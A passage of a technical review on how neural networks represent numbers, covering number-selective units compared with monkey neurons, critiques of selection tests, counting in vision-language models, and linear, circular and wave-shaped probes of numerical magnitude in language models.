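The images contained 16 different numbers of items, from 1 to 30, in three styles. In the first style, all dots had about the same radius. In the second, the dots' total area and the average distance between them stayed constant. In the third, the items had various shapes and filled an outline of constant size. There were seven images for each number in each style, or 336 in all.

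For each unit, Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of images with the variation within each group. It tested whether the unit's response varied with number, whether it varied with style, and whether the effect of number differed between styles (an interaction). Each test used a threshold of 0.01, so about one in a hundred units whose responses did not depend on number would still appear to respond to it. A unit counted as number-selective if it showed a significant effect of number but no significant effect of style or the interaction.

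In total, 3,601 units (9.6 per cent) passed. Their preferred numbers covered the whole range, although 1,110 units preferred 1 and only 19 preferred 22. As in monkeys, the tuning curves were lopsided on a linear scale and nearly symmetric on a logarithmic one.

Nasr and colleagues also trained a small additional network to detect, from the selective units alone, whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right in 81 per cent of cases and did worse with larger numbers, as Weber's law predicts. The training may have contributed to this pattern, because the non-matching images always contained 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the sample, which favours learning a criterion based on ratios.

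### Number units in untrained networks

Units tuned to number can appear even without training in object recognition. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network. Shuffling erases what the network has learned but keeps the overall distribution of its weights. Units tuned to number still appeared. The group published the full study, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim and colleagues), in 2021. KAIST, the group's university, attributes the result to the statistical complexity of the connections from each layer to the next.

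Random connections can produce number tuning by combining units whose output rises with number and units whose output falls. Suppose one unit outputs zero up to four dots and log₂ n − 2 beyond that, and another outputs 2 − log₂ n below four dots and zero from four dots up. A unit in the next layer starts from a constant of 3 and has, by chance, a weight of −1 from each. Its output is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dots, so it is tuned to 4 and symmetric on a logarithmic scale. In a layer with tens of thousands of units, some will have suitable weights by chance.

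This explanation resembles Dehaene and Changeux's model, in which summation units feed tuned ones, but it appears to conflict with a result from Nasr and colleagues. They found that only 0.5 per cent of the units in their final layer were summation units, and the tuned units remained when they switched all of these off. However, they counted a unit as a summation unit only if it had passed the selection test. They left on any units whose activity rose or fell with number but also depended on the style of the image, and these could have provided input to the tuned ones.

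### The 2020 critique

Another possible reason that number-selective units appear in untrained networks is that the selection test is too easy to pass. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test on an object-recognition network with more images. With 20 images for each number and style instead of seven, the share of selective units fell from 9.6 to about 2 per cent, and with 80 it fell to zero. In an untrained network with random weights, 12.8 per cent of units passed the original test, and this share also shrank with more images. Zhang and Wu concluded that Nasr and colleagues had used far too few images for so many units and had mistaken a statistical accident for a number sense.

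Some units will certainly pass by chance. If none of the 37,632 units responded to number or style, the expected number of passes would be

37,632 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 369

The first factor after the number of units is the chance of a false effect of number, and the other two are the chances of correctly finding no effect of style and no interaction. Nasr and colleagues found 3,601 selective units, almost ten times as many as expected by chance, so false effects of number can explain only about a tenth of them. Using more images would not remove these false effects, because a threshold of 0.01 lets through about 1 per cent of units insensitive to number at any sample size.

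The larger problem is that a unit passes the other half of the test when the analysis fails to detect an influence other than number. Suppose 1,000 units respond strongly to number and slightly to dot size. If seven images per condition reveal the influence of size in only 20 per cent of them, the other 800 count as purely number-selective. With 80 images per condition, the analysis detects the influence in nearly all 1,000, so they fail the test. This would explain why the share in Zhang and Wu's experiment fell below even the 1 per cent expected from units that respond to neither number nor size. Their result is strong evidence that hardly any unit in the object-recognition network responds to number alone, but it does not show that the units carry no information about number.

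Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to classify dot images by number. In this network, 68.4 per cent of units were selective for number, and about 60 per cent still met the test for selectivity with 100 images per condition. The network classified 95.6 per cent of new images of the same kind correctly. When the dots varied 50 per cent more in size, accuracy dropped to 64.2 per cent, although it stayed high for up to four dots. Having many number-selective units therefore did not guarantee that the network could recognise number in unfamiliar displays.

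### Number spread across many units

Zhang and Wu had used pictures of dots to test a network trained on photographs, a mismatch that might have hidden its number units. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, instead used computer-generated images of everyday objects for both training and testing. They trained one type of network to name the objects, one to give their number and one to do both, then ran the selection test with 16,000 images. Only 147 units passed in the object network, 71 in the combined network and 19 in the number network. All three are below the 369 expected by chance if units responded to neither number nor appearance, so almost every unit must have responded to the appearance of the images.

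The networks with number training could nevertheless tell the 16 numbers apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.06, the number network scored 0.64 and the combined network 0.69. Both scored lower on objects that had not appeared in training, but still generalised to them. The object network did poorly. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, had more success with photorealistic scenes, perhaps because their network had to separate only six widely spaced numbers. Brandes and colleagues point out that a decoder for that network improved when it ignored the number-selective units. Units that each respond to several visual properties can evidently represent number through their combined activity.

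Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed individual units in a network as it learned to classify sets of one to nine dots by number. The network's four layers model successive stages of the visual pathway, and the last represents the intraparietal sulcus. The network had already learned to recognise objects. Training on the dot sets raised its accuracy from 13.1 per cent, near chance, to 99.6 per cent.

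Of the units in the last layer that had passed the selection test for number before training, 2.9 per cent kept their preferred number afterwards, 17 per cent switched to another and 80 per cent stopped being selective. After training, 86 per cent of all units in that layer responded both to number and to other features of the display. Switching off the units that had kept their preferred number did not reduce accuracy, partly because there were so few of them, whereas switching off all the others in the layer reduced it substantially. Together, these two results still make it unlikely that the later skill is based on the number units present before training.

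Training on ordinary images improves a network's representation of number without increasing the share of selective units. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AlexNet before and after training on photographs. The share of selective units fell from 7.7 to 5.7 per cent, and a linear classifier could pick the larger of two sets almost equally well from either network (84.5 and 85.4 per cent). Cho and colleagues then trained the classifier to pick which of two sets of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white. When the other set contained more white dots, accuracy was 49.9 per cent (chance) with the untrained network and 60.6 per cent with the trained one.

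In all 12 network designs that Cho and colleagues examined, training increased the angle between the directions in activation space that represent number and those that represent proportion. To test whether the angle matters, they altered the activations to make it larger or smaller. When the angle was larger, deleting the directions for one quantity did less damage to a linear decoder for the other, while the accuracy of newly fitted decoders barely changed. The researchers added the decoders to the networks, so the experiment shows how easily number can be separated from proportion but not whether the networks use that separation.

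Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, found better generalisation than Zhang and Wu using a quite different training task. They trained a network to classify, from images taken before and after an action, whether someone had added an object to the scene, removed one or only shaken the scene. The training scenes contained at most three objects, but the network's internal representation placed new images along a line in order of number, up to the 30 objects tested. Adding and removing objects changes their number whatever they look like, which may be why this task encouraged an ordered representation. However, the network's accuracy at recognising actions declined beyond three objects, so it could not use this order itself.

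### Counting in vision-language models

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, which the language model receives as image tokens alongside the tokens of the question. A wrong count could therefore arise because the encoder's vectors don't preserve the number of objects or because the language model fails to turn that number into the right word.

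In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 10,800 artificial images to locate such errors. The images cover 12 numbers from 1 to 100, three kinds of object and six conditions, with 50 images for each combination. Three conditions vary how number relates to total area and spacing, and the others successively remove texture, shape and colour. Seven open models chose from a list of possible answers. Their accuracy ranged from 16 to 84 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Most of these models are small, so their accuracy is not a guide to how well the strongest current systems count.

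The four better models were right 95 per cent of the time for 1 to 4 objects and 86 per cent of the time for 5 to 20. Their accuracy fell to 52 per cent between 20 and 100 objects, and above 50 objects all the models underestimated the number on average. The choice of model affected the results far more than the visual condition did.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of each layer. The probes could decode number from early layers of the vision encoder in both good and bad models. Differences appeared only in the later layers of the language model, where number remained decodable in the better models but became harder to decode in the others. The scores of InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B, 16 and 77 per cent, support this account, because the two models use the same type of vision encoder but language models of very different sizes.

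The early decodability is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fu and colleagues trained their probes on images in which every dot had the same area. Total coloured area was therefore proportional to number, so a probe that added up colour would succeed even if the network did not represent number. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, warn that on simple synthetic images a probe can exceed 99 per cent accuracy even before the model has processed the input.

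Che and colleagues used patching instead, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This model gave the right answer for 76 per cent of images with up to ten black dots. They made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They then copied the activations of selected tokens at one layer from the run on one image into the run on the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match the first image.

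Before layer 15, replacing all the image tokens usually changed the answer. This is unsurprising for the first layers, where replacing them amounts to swapping the pictures. From layer 15 onwards, the effect dropped sharply, while replacing only the last token of the prompt changed the answer increasingly often, peaking at layer 23. Between these layers, then, the model moves the information that determines its answer from the image tokens to the last token. Che and colleagues also converted the last token's activations directly into word predictions. The correct number entered the top ten candidates between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first at layers 27 and 28.

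Attention moves information through parallel components called heads. Che and colleagues patched each head separately and classed 43 of 784 (5.5 per cent) as important for counting. Some in layers 18 to 24 drew on the parts of the image that contained objects, and their outputs corresponded to number words. Others in later layers drew little on the image and seemed to collect information that earlier heads had transferred.

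Patching shows that these tokens and heads affect the answer, but it does not fully establish that they carry number rather than a related quantity, because adding dots to a picture also adds black area. Che and colleagues applied their findings by training the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons and directing its attention to the objects. Its accuracy on photorealistic images rose from 73 to 85 per cent. More than half of the gain came from ordinary training on the pictures alone, so the improvement only modestly supports their account of the heads.

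### Units and neurons compared

The closest comparison is between the units that Nasr and colleagues selected and the prefrontal neurons that Nieder and Merten recorded in monkeys, because both experiments used sets of up to 30 dots.

| | Units in the image network | Neurons in monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Share selective for number | 9.6% | 29% while the dots were visible |
| Width of tuning curves on a logarithmic scale | About constant | About constant |
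| Response to the preferred number on error trials, relative to correct trials | 91% | About 70% |

The constant tuning width is a real similarity, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Zhang and Wu obtained similar curves from untrained networks with random weights. Training on photographs does sharpen the tuning. Cho and colleagues measured a selectivity index of 0.569 before training and 0.948 after.

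Symmetric curves fitted the units' responses significantly better on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, but they fitted just as well on square-root and cube-root scales. The exact form of the compression is therefore as uncertain in these units as it is in monkeys.

Responses are weaker on error trials for different reasons in monkeys and in the network. A monkey may make an error because its attention lapses or its neurons fire irregularly. The network has neither problem, so its errors must come from differences between images with the same number of dots. A drop to 91 per cent means some images excite the relevant units less than others.

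The critique of the selection test also applies to the monkey neurons, because Nasr and colleagues took both the test and the number of images from the monkey experiments. A neuron that responds slightly to dot size could pass the test for the same reason a network unit could. Nieder and Merten's split-half check rules out pure chance but not a small influence of the dots' appearance.

Learning may also affect the monkey brain and the network differently. After monkeys learned to discriminate number, neurons in the parietal area VIP responded much as before, whereas the parietal layer in Mistry and colleagues' network changed almost completely. But Mistry and colleagues followed every unit, while the monkey result describes the whole population, in which changes in individual neurons could cancel out.

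Nasr and colleagues showed that an additional network could read number from the selective units, but they did not test whether those units affect object recognition, the one task the original network had learned. There is better evidence that networks use these signals when they report number themselves. Switching off units in Mistry and colleagues' network changed its answers, as did patching tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In monkeys, silencing the parietal areas also impaired judgements of colour. None of these experiments changed only the units or neurons that prefer one particular number, so they do not show whether the answers depend on a tuned code specifically.

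## Probes that read numbers, years and places from language models

Researchers usually look for magnitudes in language models with linear probes rather than by examining individual units. In a prominent early example from 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people and creative works, along with news headlines, through the Llama-2 models. They fitted a ridge probe to the last token's activations at every layer. Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

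### Places and dates

The table shows their results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B. The R² values are for items not used to train the probes, at a layer 60 per cent of the way through the network.

| Items | Number | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, group included | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
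| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probes were small networks with 256 units. They scored at most 0.015 higher than the linear probes and did worse on three of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore concluded that the models represent places and dates linearly, or at least that linear probes can decode them.

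The last two columns help show whether the probe merely supplies the coordinates of each place's country. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without a whole group, such as one country or one century, and then tested it on that group. An item's error is the share of items with predictions closer to its true position than its own prediction, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but leaving out a century hardly changed it. The probes tended to place an unseen country in the right direction on the map but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

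They also found single units whose activation varies with dates. When they held the activation of one such unit in Llama-2-7B constant, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book.

### How much fixed word vectors already contain

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probes for places and historical figures using static word vectors. A word's static vector summarises which other words tend to appear near it. The vector is the same in every context, and no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.47 for latitude, 0.53 for longitude and 0.50 for year of death, compared with 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people or places with the same name, reached 0.79, 0.79 and 0.80 on the items they cover. A high R² is therefore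 not enough to show that a model has built a map or a timeline.

A probe can reach an R² near 0.9 without locating places precisely within their countries. A predictor that assigns every place its country's average coordinates scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between true latitude and the latitude decoded from Llama-2-7B was only 0.35, though this was higher than the 0.06 for word vectors.

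When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than always guessing the mean. Probes for dates did better when the missing period lay between others. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. For the three middle periods, the median error with Llama-2-7B was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years for randomly chosen people. It was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. The probe can interpolate between periods but extrapolates badly, which fits the small effect of leaving out a century in the earlier study. A larger model might extrapolate better.

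*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) identified a few directions in a model's activations that predict the birth year it will state. Patching activations along these directions, to test whether the model uses them, changed the stated year but had large side effects, so the directions may encode numerical range in general.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied years written in the text. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", while after a future year it predicts "is" or "will". In layers 4 to 22 of OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction along which swapping values between two prompts switched the tense. They found none in a network with random weights. The test checks only tense, however, so a direction that distinguished past from future without ordering the years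 would also pass. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that early layers in ten models reflect a year's numerical value, while deeper layers also reflect its distance from a reference date.

### Numbers in addition problems

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) probed two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B as they read 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. Ridge probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activations at its last digit.

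R² was high at every layer, including the first, but digit count alone could produce a high score here. If numbers are spread evenly within each length, the variance of log₂ x is about 74.3 overall and only 0.72 among numbers of the same length. A probe that detects nothing but length would therefore score

R² = 1 − 0.72/74.3 ≈ 0.99

In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for many numbers of the same length. By layer 10 its predictions followed the actual values closely, but at every layer fewer than half of them were within 1 per cent of the true number.

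Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, so Zhu and colleagues inferred that the models encode numbers linearly or nearly so. Because the probes predicted logarithms, their success does not settle whether the models space numbers logarithmically or linearly, which remains disputed.

Patching showed that a model does not always use what a probe can decode. Mistral-7B processes numbers digit by digit, and by the last digit a probe can decode the whole number. Zhu and colleagues gave it 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the 8 with the activation at the last digit of 9999. The answer rose from 6912 to 6913, as if only the last digit had changed. It should have risen to 11233 if the model used the whole value decodable there.

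Steering gave some evidence that the model uses the size of the result. Pushing the activations in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the model's answer made the answer larger in 73 per cent of cases. The push did not add a controlled amount, and in one example the answer rose from 6455 to 12515.

### Comparing numbers in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", where one number is in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. Seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50 to 70 per cent of these questions correctly, although models answered perfectly when both numbers were in the same notation.

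The models' activations nevertheless contained precise information about the size of numbers. In Mistral-7B, one linear projection recovered the logarithms of numbers in both notations with an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of about 2.3 per cent. A probe that detected only the number of digits would have a median error of nearly 60 per cent if the numbers were spread evenly within each length, so this one detects much more than length.

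On numbers from scientific papers, the median error rose to 19.06 per cent and R² fell to 0.51. R² is the more complete measure here, because the median does not reflect how large the errors are in the worse half of the predictions. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in papers and that the model may represent these roles along different directions.

The probes also transferred poorly between notations. One trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The near-perfect probe was trained on both. It may have found a common scale, or it may have added two partly separate directions, one for each notation. The single projection is therefore weaker evidence of a shared representation than it appears from its R².

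One can compare two numbers by using the probe to estimate the magnitude of each. This fails when the numbers differ by less than about 15 per cent, because the estimates are too noisy. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the last token of the question to classify directly which number was larger. The table compares this probe's accuracy with that of the models' stated answers, in per cent.

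| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer, fine-tuned | Stated answer, fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
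| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |

The first two columns are not directly comparable, because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs while the models were given a single worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always chose the second number, which was the right answer in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first. More examples helped all the models, but with up to five, the small models still performed at about chance when the numbers differed by less than 7 per cent.

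Fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the same kind of pairs raised the average accuracy of their stated answers from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the models had not learned to report the comparison in this format.

Yuchi and colleagues then tested whether improving the internal representation would improve the answers. During fine-tuning, they minimised

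total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The second term rewards activations from which a probe can easily identify the larger number. Adding it raised average accuracy by a further 3.2 percentage points, to 94.8 per cent, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse. The gain suggests that better representations lead to better answers, but it could also come from the extra training signal that the term provides about the same comparisons. Yuchi and colleagues did not change the representations while a model was answering, which would have tested their effect more directly.

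### Detecting addition errors before the answer

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and probed its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. The model got half of the 800 problems wrong. In the last layers, probes decoded the first digit of the answer the model was about to give with about 92 per cent accuracy. Other probes decoded the first digit of the correct answer about equally well, even though the model often failed to give it.

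An ordinary linear probe failed at both tasks because the digits lay roughly on a circle. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, but a linear probe's output has to rise steadily from 0 to 9. Sun and colleagues succeeded with a probe that projects the activations onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent.

To detect errors, the researchers compared the decoded answer with the decoded correct result and predicted a mistake when the two differed. Most versions of this detector were right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

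A probe might do the addition itself instead of reading the model's result. To check this, Sun and colleagues decoded the digits of the two input numbers at layer 5, with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Probes could decode the correct sum only in much deeper layers, so having the inputs available was not enough for a probe to produce the sum. The check isn't conclusive, because deeper layers may hold the inputs in a form that is easier for a probe to add. Sun and colleagues favour the cautious reading that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

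Detectors trained on these bare sums were about 85 per cent accurate on the steps of word problems. They correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, and asking the model to redo those steps corrected up to 21 of them (11.8 per cent). They also flagged 22 correct steps, which the model left unchanged under most versions of the request.

### How probes can mislead

Random vectors show how Cacioli's probe could fit 26 numbers perfectly. Suppose a network gave each of those numbers a vector of 4,096 random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. These vectors contain no information about size. The probe has to predict log₂ of each number, which averages 4.96 over the 26. Let hᵢ be the vector of the i-th number and dᵢ the difference between its target and that average. Now set b = 4.96 and

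w = (d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + d₂₆h₂₆) / 4,096

For the number 70, the target is 6.13, so d is 1.17. A random vector's product with itself is about 4,096, so the term for 70 contributes 1.17 × 4,096 / 4,096 = 1.17. Its product with any other random vector is typically about 64 in size, positive or negative, so the other 25 terms largely cancel and together shift the result by about 0.2. The prediction is close to 4.96 + 1.17 = 6.13. Over all 26 numbers, R² is about 0.99. Adjusting the weights further raises it to exactly 1, because the probe has 4,097 adjustable values and only 26 equations.

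The probe fails on new numbers. The random vector for 250 is unrelated to the other 26, so the prediction stays near 4.96, which corresponds to about 31. The same would happen for 12. This problem can affect any magnitude with few distinct values, such as the 35 years that *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) decodes in five languages. Besides testing on new values, researchers can look for the magnitude without fitting a probe to it. Cacioli required the main axis of variation among the 26 vectors to have a correlation above 0.80 with log magnitude.

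Even with plenty of data, a probe may memorise words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. As a control, they gave each word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Zhu and colleagues adapted this control by training probes to predict random numbers with as many digits as the real ones. Probes for the real numbers did better, so digit count alone cannot explain their accuracy.

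Scores are also too high when training and test items are closely related. A probe could date a song from the band alone if the band's other songs were in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all works by the same creator together in either the training set or the test set, and did the same with buildings in the same New York complex.

Other properties may vary with a number's magnitude. Small numbers, for example, have fewer digits and are more common in text. Cacioli compared the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency and found that the distances between the nouns' vectors followed meaning, not frequency. Among the numbers, log magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, and digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent.

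Researchers can test whether a probe relies only on a suspected correlate by shuffling the labels while holding that correlate constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict which hidden states lead to success on a task. Success rates varied with position in the text, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

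Testing a probe on a different kind of data can reveal that it relies on an unsuspected correlate of the quantity it is meant to read. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write. In its synthetic datasets, a single feature of the prompt determined that number, so a probe could succeed by detecting the feature and then fail on other text.

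## Measurements of shape: logarithmic lines, circles and helices

A probe can recover a number from a model's activations without revealing how far apart the model places different numbers. Researchers who measured this spacing have variously described it as a logarithmically compressed line, a circle for each digit, a combination of waves, or a mixture of numerical size and spelling. Much of the disagreement comes from which numbers each group tested and what its method could detect.

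### A compressed number line

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the numbers that the vectors stand for. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, applied it to six language models. They gave each model prompts of the form "7=7, 104=104, 12=12, 998=" and recorded the activations at the final equals sign. The numbers ranged from 1 to 20 or lay within about 20 of a larger power of ten, such as 100 or 1,000. The researchers averaged each group's positions along the main direction and described the gaps between successive groups with

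gap between groups i and i + 1 ≈ α × β^i

The factor β measures how fast the gaps grow. On a linear scale it would be 10, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale these gaps are equal, so β would be 1. The six models had values between 0.54 and 1.33, so their spacing was much closer to logarithmic than to linear.

Larger numbers also take more tokens in many models, and a model that represented only length could space the groups similarly. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with random letter strings of the same length. In Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between size and position was 0.97 for numbers but 0.45 for letters. In Pythia-2.8B, letters gave almost the same correlation as numbers (0.89 and 0.94) and almost the same β (0.53 and 0.54), so length alone could explain that model's number line. In Llama-3.1-8B,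 the correlation for numbers was 0.41, too low to conclude much from the spacing.

The compression also depended on the method. Partial least squares, which finds the direction that varies most closely with the number itself, gave values of β from 1.15 to 14.87. The target values grew tenfold from group to group, so this method favours directions that separate the largest numbers from the rest. PCA does not have this bias, so it measures spacing better, but its main direction captured only 31 to 60 per cent of the variation in these models, and the rest could contain a different code.

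### Circles and waves

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80 per cent had a single wrong digit. For a sum of 833, 633 was a more typical mistake than 834. If the model were adding noisy magnitudes, its wrong answers would usually be slightly too high or too low. It was also about as accurate at comparing numbers that differed only in their units digit (94 per cent) as numbers that differed only in their hundreds digit (92 per cent).

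To look for digits in the activations, Levy and Geva trained a circular probe, like that of Sun and colleagues, for each digit position. Its two values should match a digit t's coordinates on the circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

After training on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit of 91 per cent of another 200 numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. Llama 3 reads each number up to 999 as a single token, so its digit code cannot simply come from reading the digits separately. Accuracy stayed below 20 per cent in most other number bases. A probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so this failure does not rule out a coarse code for overall size.

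Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. Reversing the signs of both values that place a digit on its circle moves the digit halfway round, which adds or subtracts 5. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. They made this change at layer 3 while the model completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and a close one in about half. A comparable change along a straight direction representing the whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact changes suggests that the model also represents the number in other ways.

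Other researchers found periodic codes in embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) studied models that have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. Its sinusoidal probe describes each integer by the values of many sine and cosine waves at that integer, and learns to match embeddings to these descriptions. In most models, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on integers it had not been trained on. It also did better than linear and logarithmic probes. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

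Kadlčík and colleagues see this result as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly. However, they counted a prediction as correct only if it was the exact integer, so a probe that predicted 690 for 700 would get no credit, even though it had recovered the size well. OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the periodic code in their data. Its embeddings fit the wave pattern poorly, yet it got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong.

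Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the search to later layers and to numbers in ordinary text. Their probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave. Across six models from three families, its accuracy at identifying the exact number was usually above 90 per cent, though lower in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on one middle layer also worked on the other middle layers. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both.

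The same researchers steered activations towards the wave pattern of the right answer when a model was about to give a wrong one. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the experiment shows that the models can use such patterns, but it does not show that a distorted pattern caused the original errors.

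Periodic codes appear only after some kinds of training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared transformers trained on addition. A circular probe read the last digit from the embeddings with 84 per cent accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit numbers, but with only 11 per cent accuracy, about chance, in a model trained on three-digit numbers.

### Size mixed with spelling

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) measured spacing from models' answers, a method that also works for models whose activations are not public. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried to predict the ratings from two measures. One was numerical similarity, which in their formula is approximately the smaller number divided by the larger. The other was edit distance, the smallest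 number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For 100 and 200, numerical similarity is 0.5 and edit distance is 1.

Numerical similarity and edit distance together predicted the ratings with an average R² of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for numerical similarity alone and 0.21 for edit distance alone. Replacing the ratio with the ordinary difference between the numbers lowered the combined R² to 0.57, which supports a compressed number scale. Writing the numbers as "int(100)" or "str(100)", which in code marks them as integers or text, changed the relative influence of size and spelling but eliminated neither.

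The same mixture of numerical distance and edit distance appeared in linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The output of a probe trained to predict numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since numbers with the same leading digits tend to be close in size.

The mixture can lead to bad decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. The first shares more digits with 785, but the second is much closer in value. On problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 0.02 per cent. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47 and 0.4 per cent.

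A separate circle for each digit would produce such a mixture. The numbers 785 and 685 would differ on only one circle, while 785 and 791 would differ on two. The similarity ratings therefore do not require a separate code for spelling.

### How one vector can hold both codes

Suppose that a model gives each number n a vector with three entries:

h(n) = (5 log₁₀ n, cos(36n°), sin(36n°))

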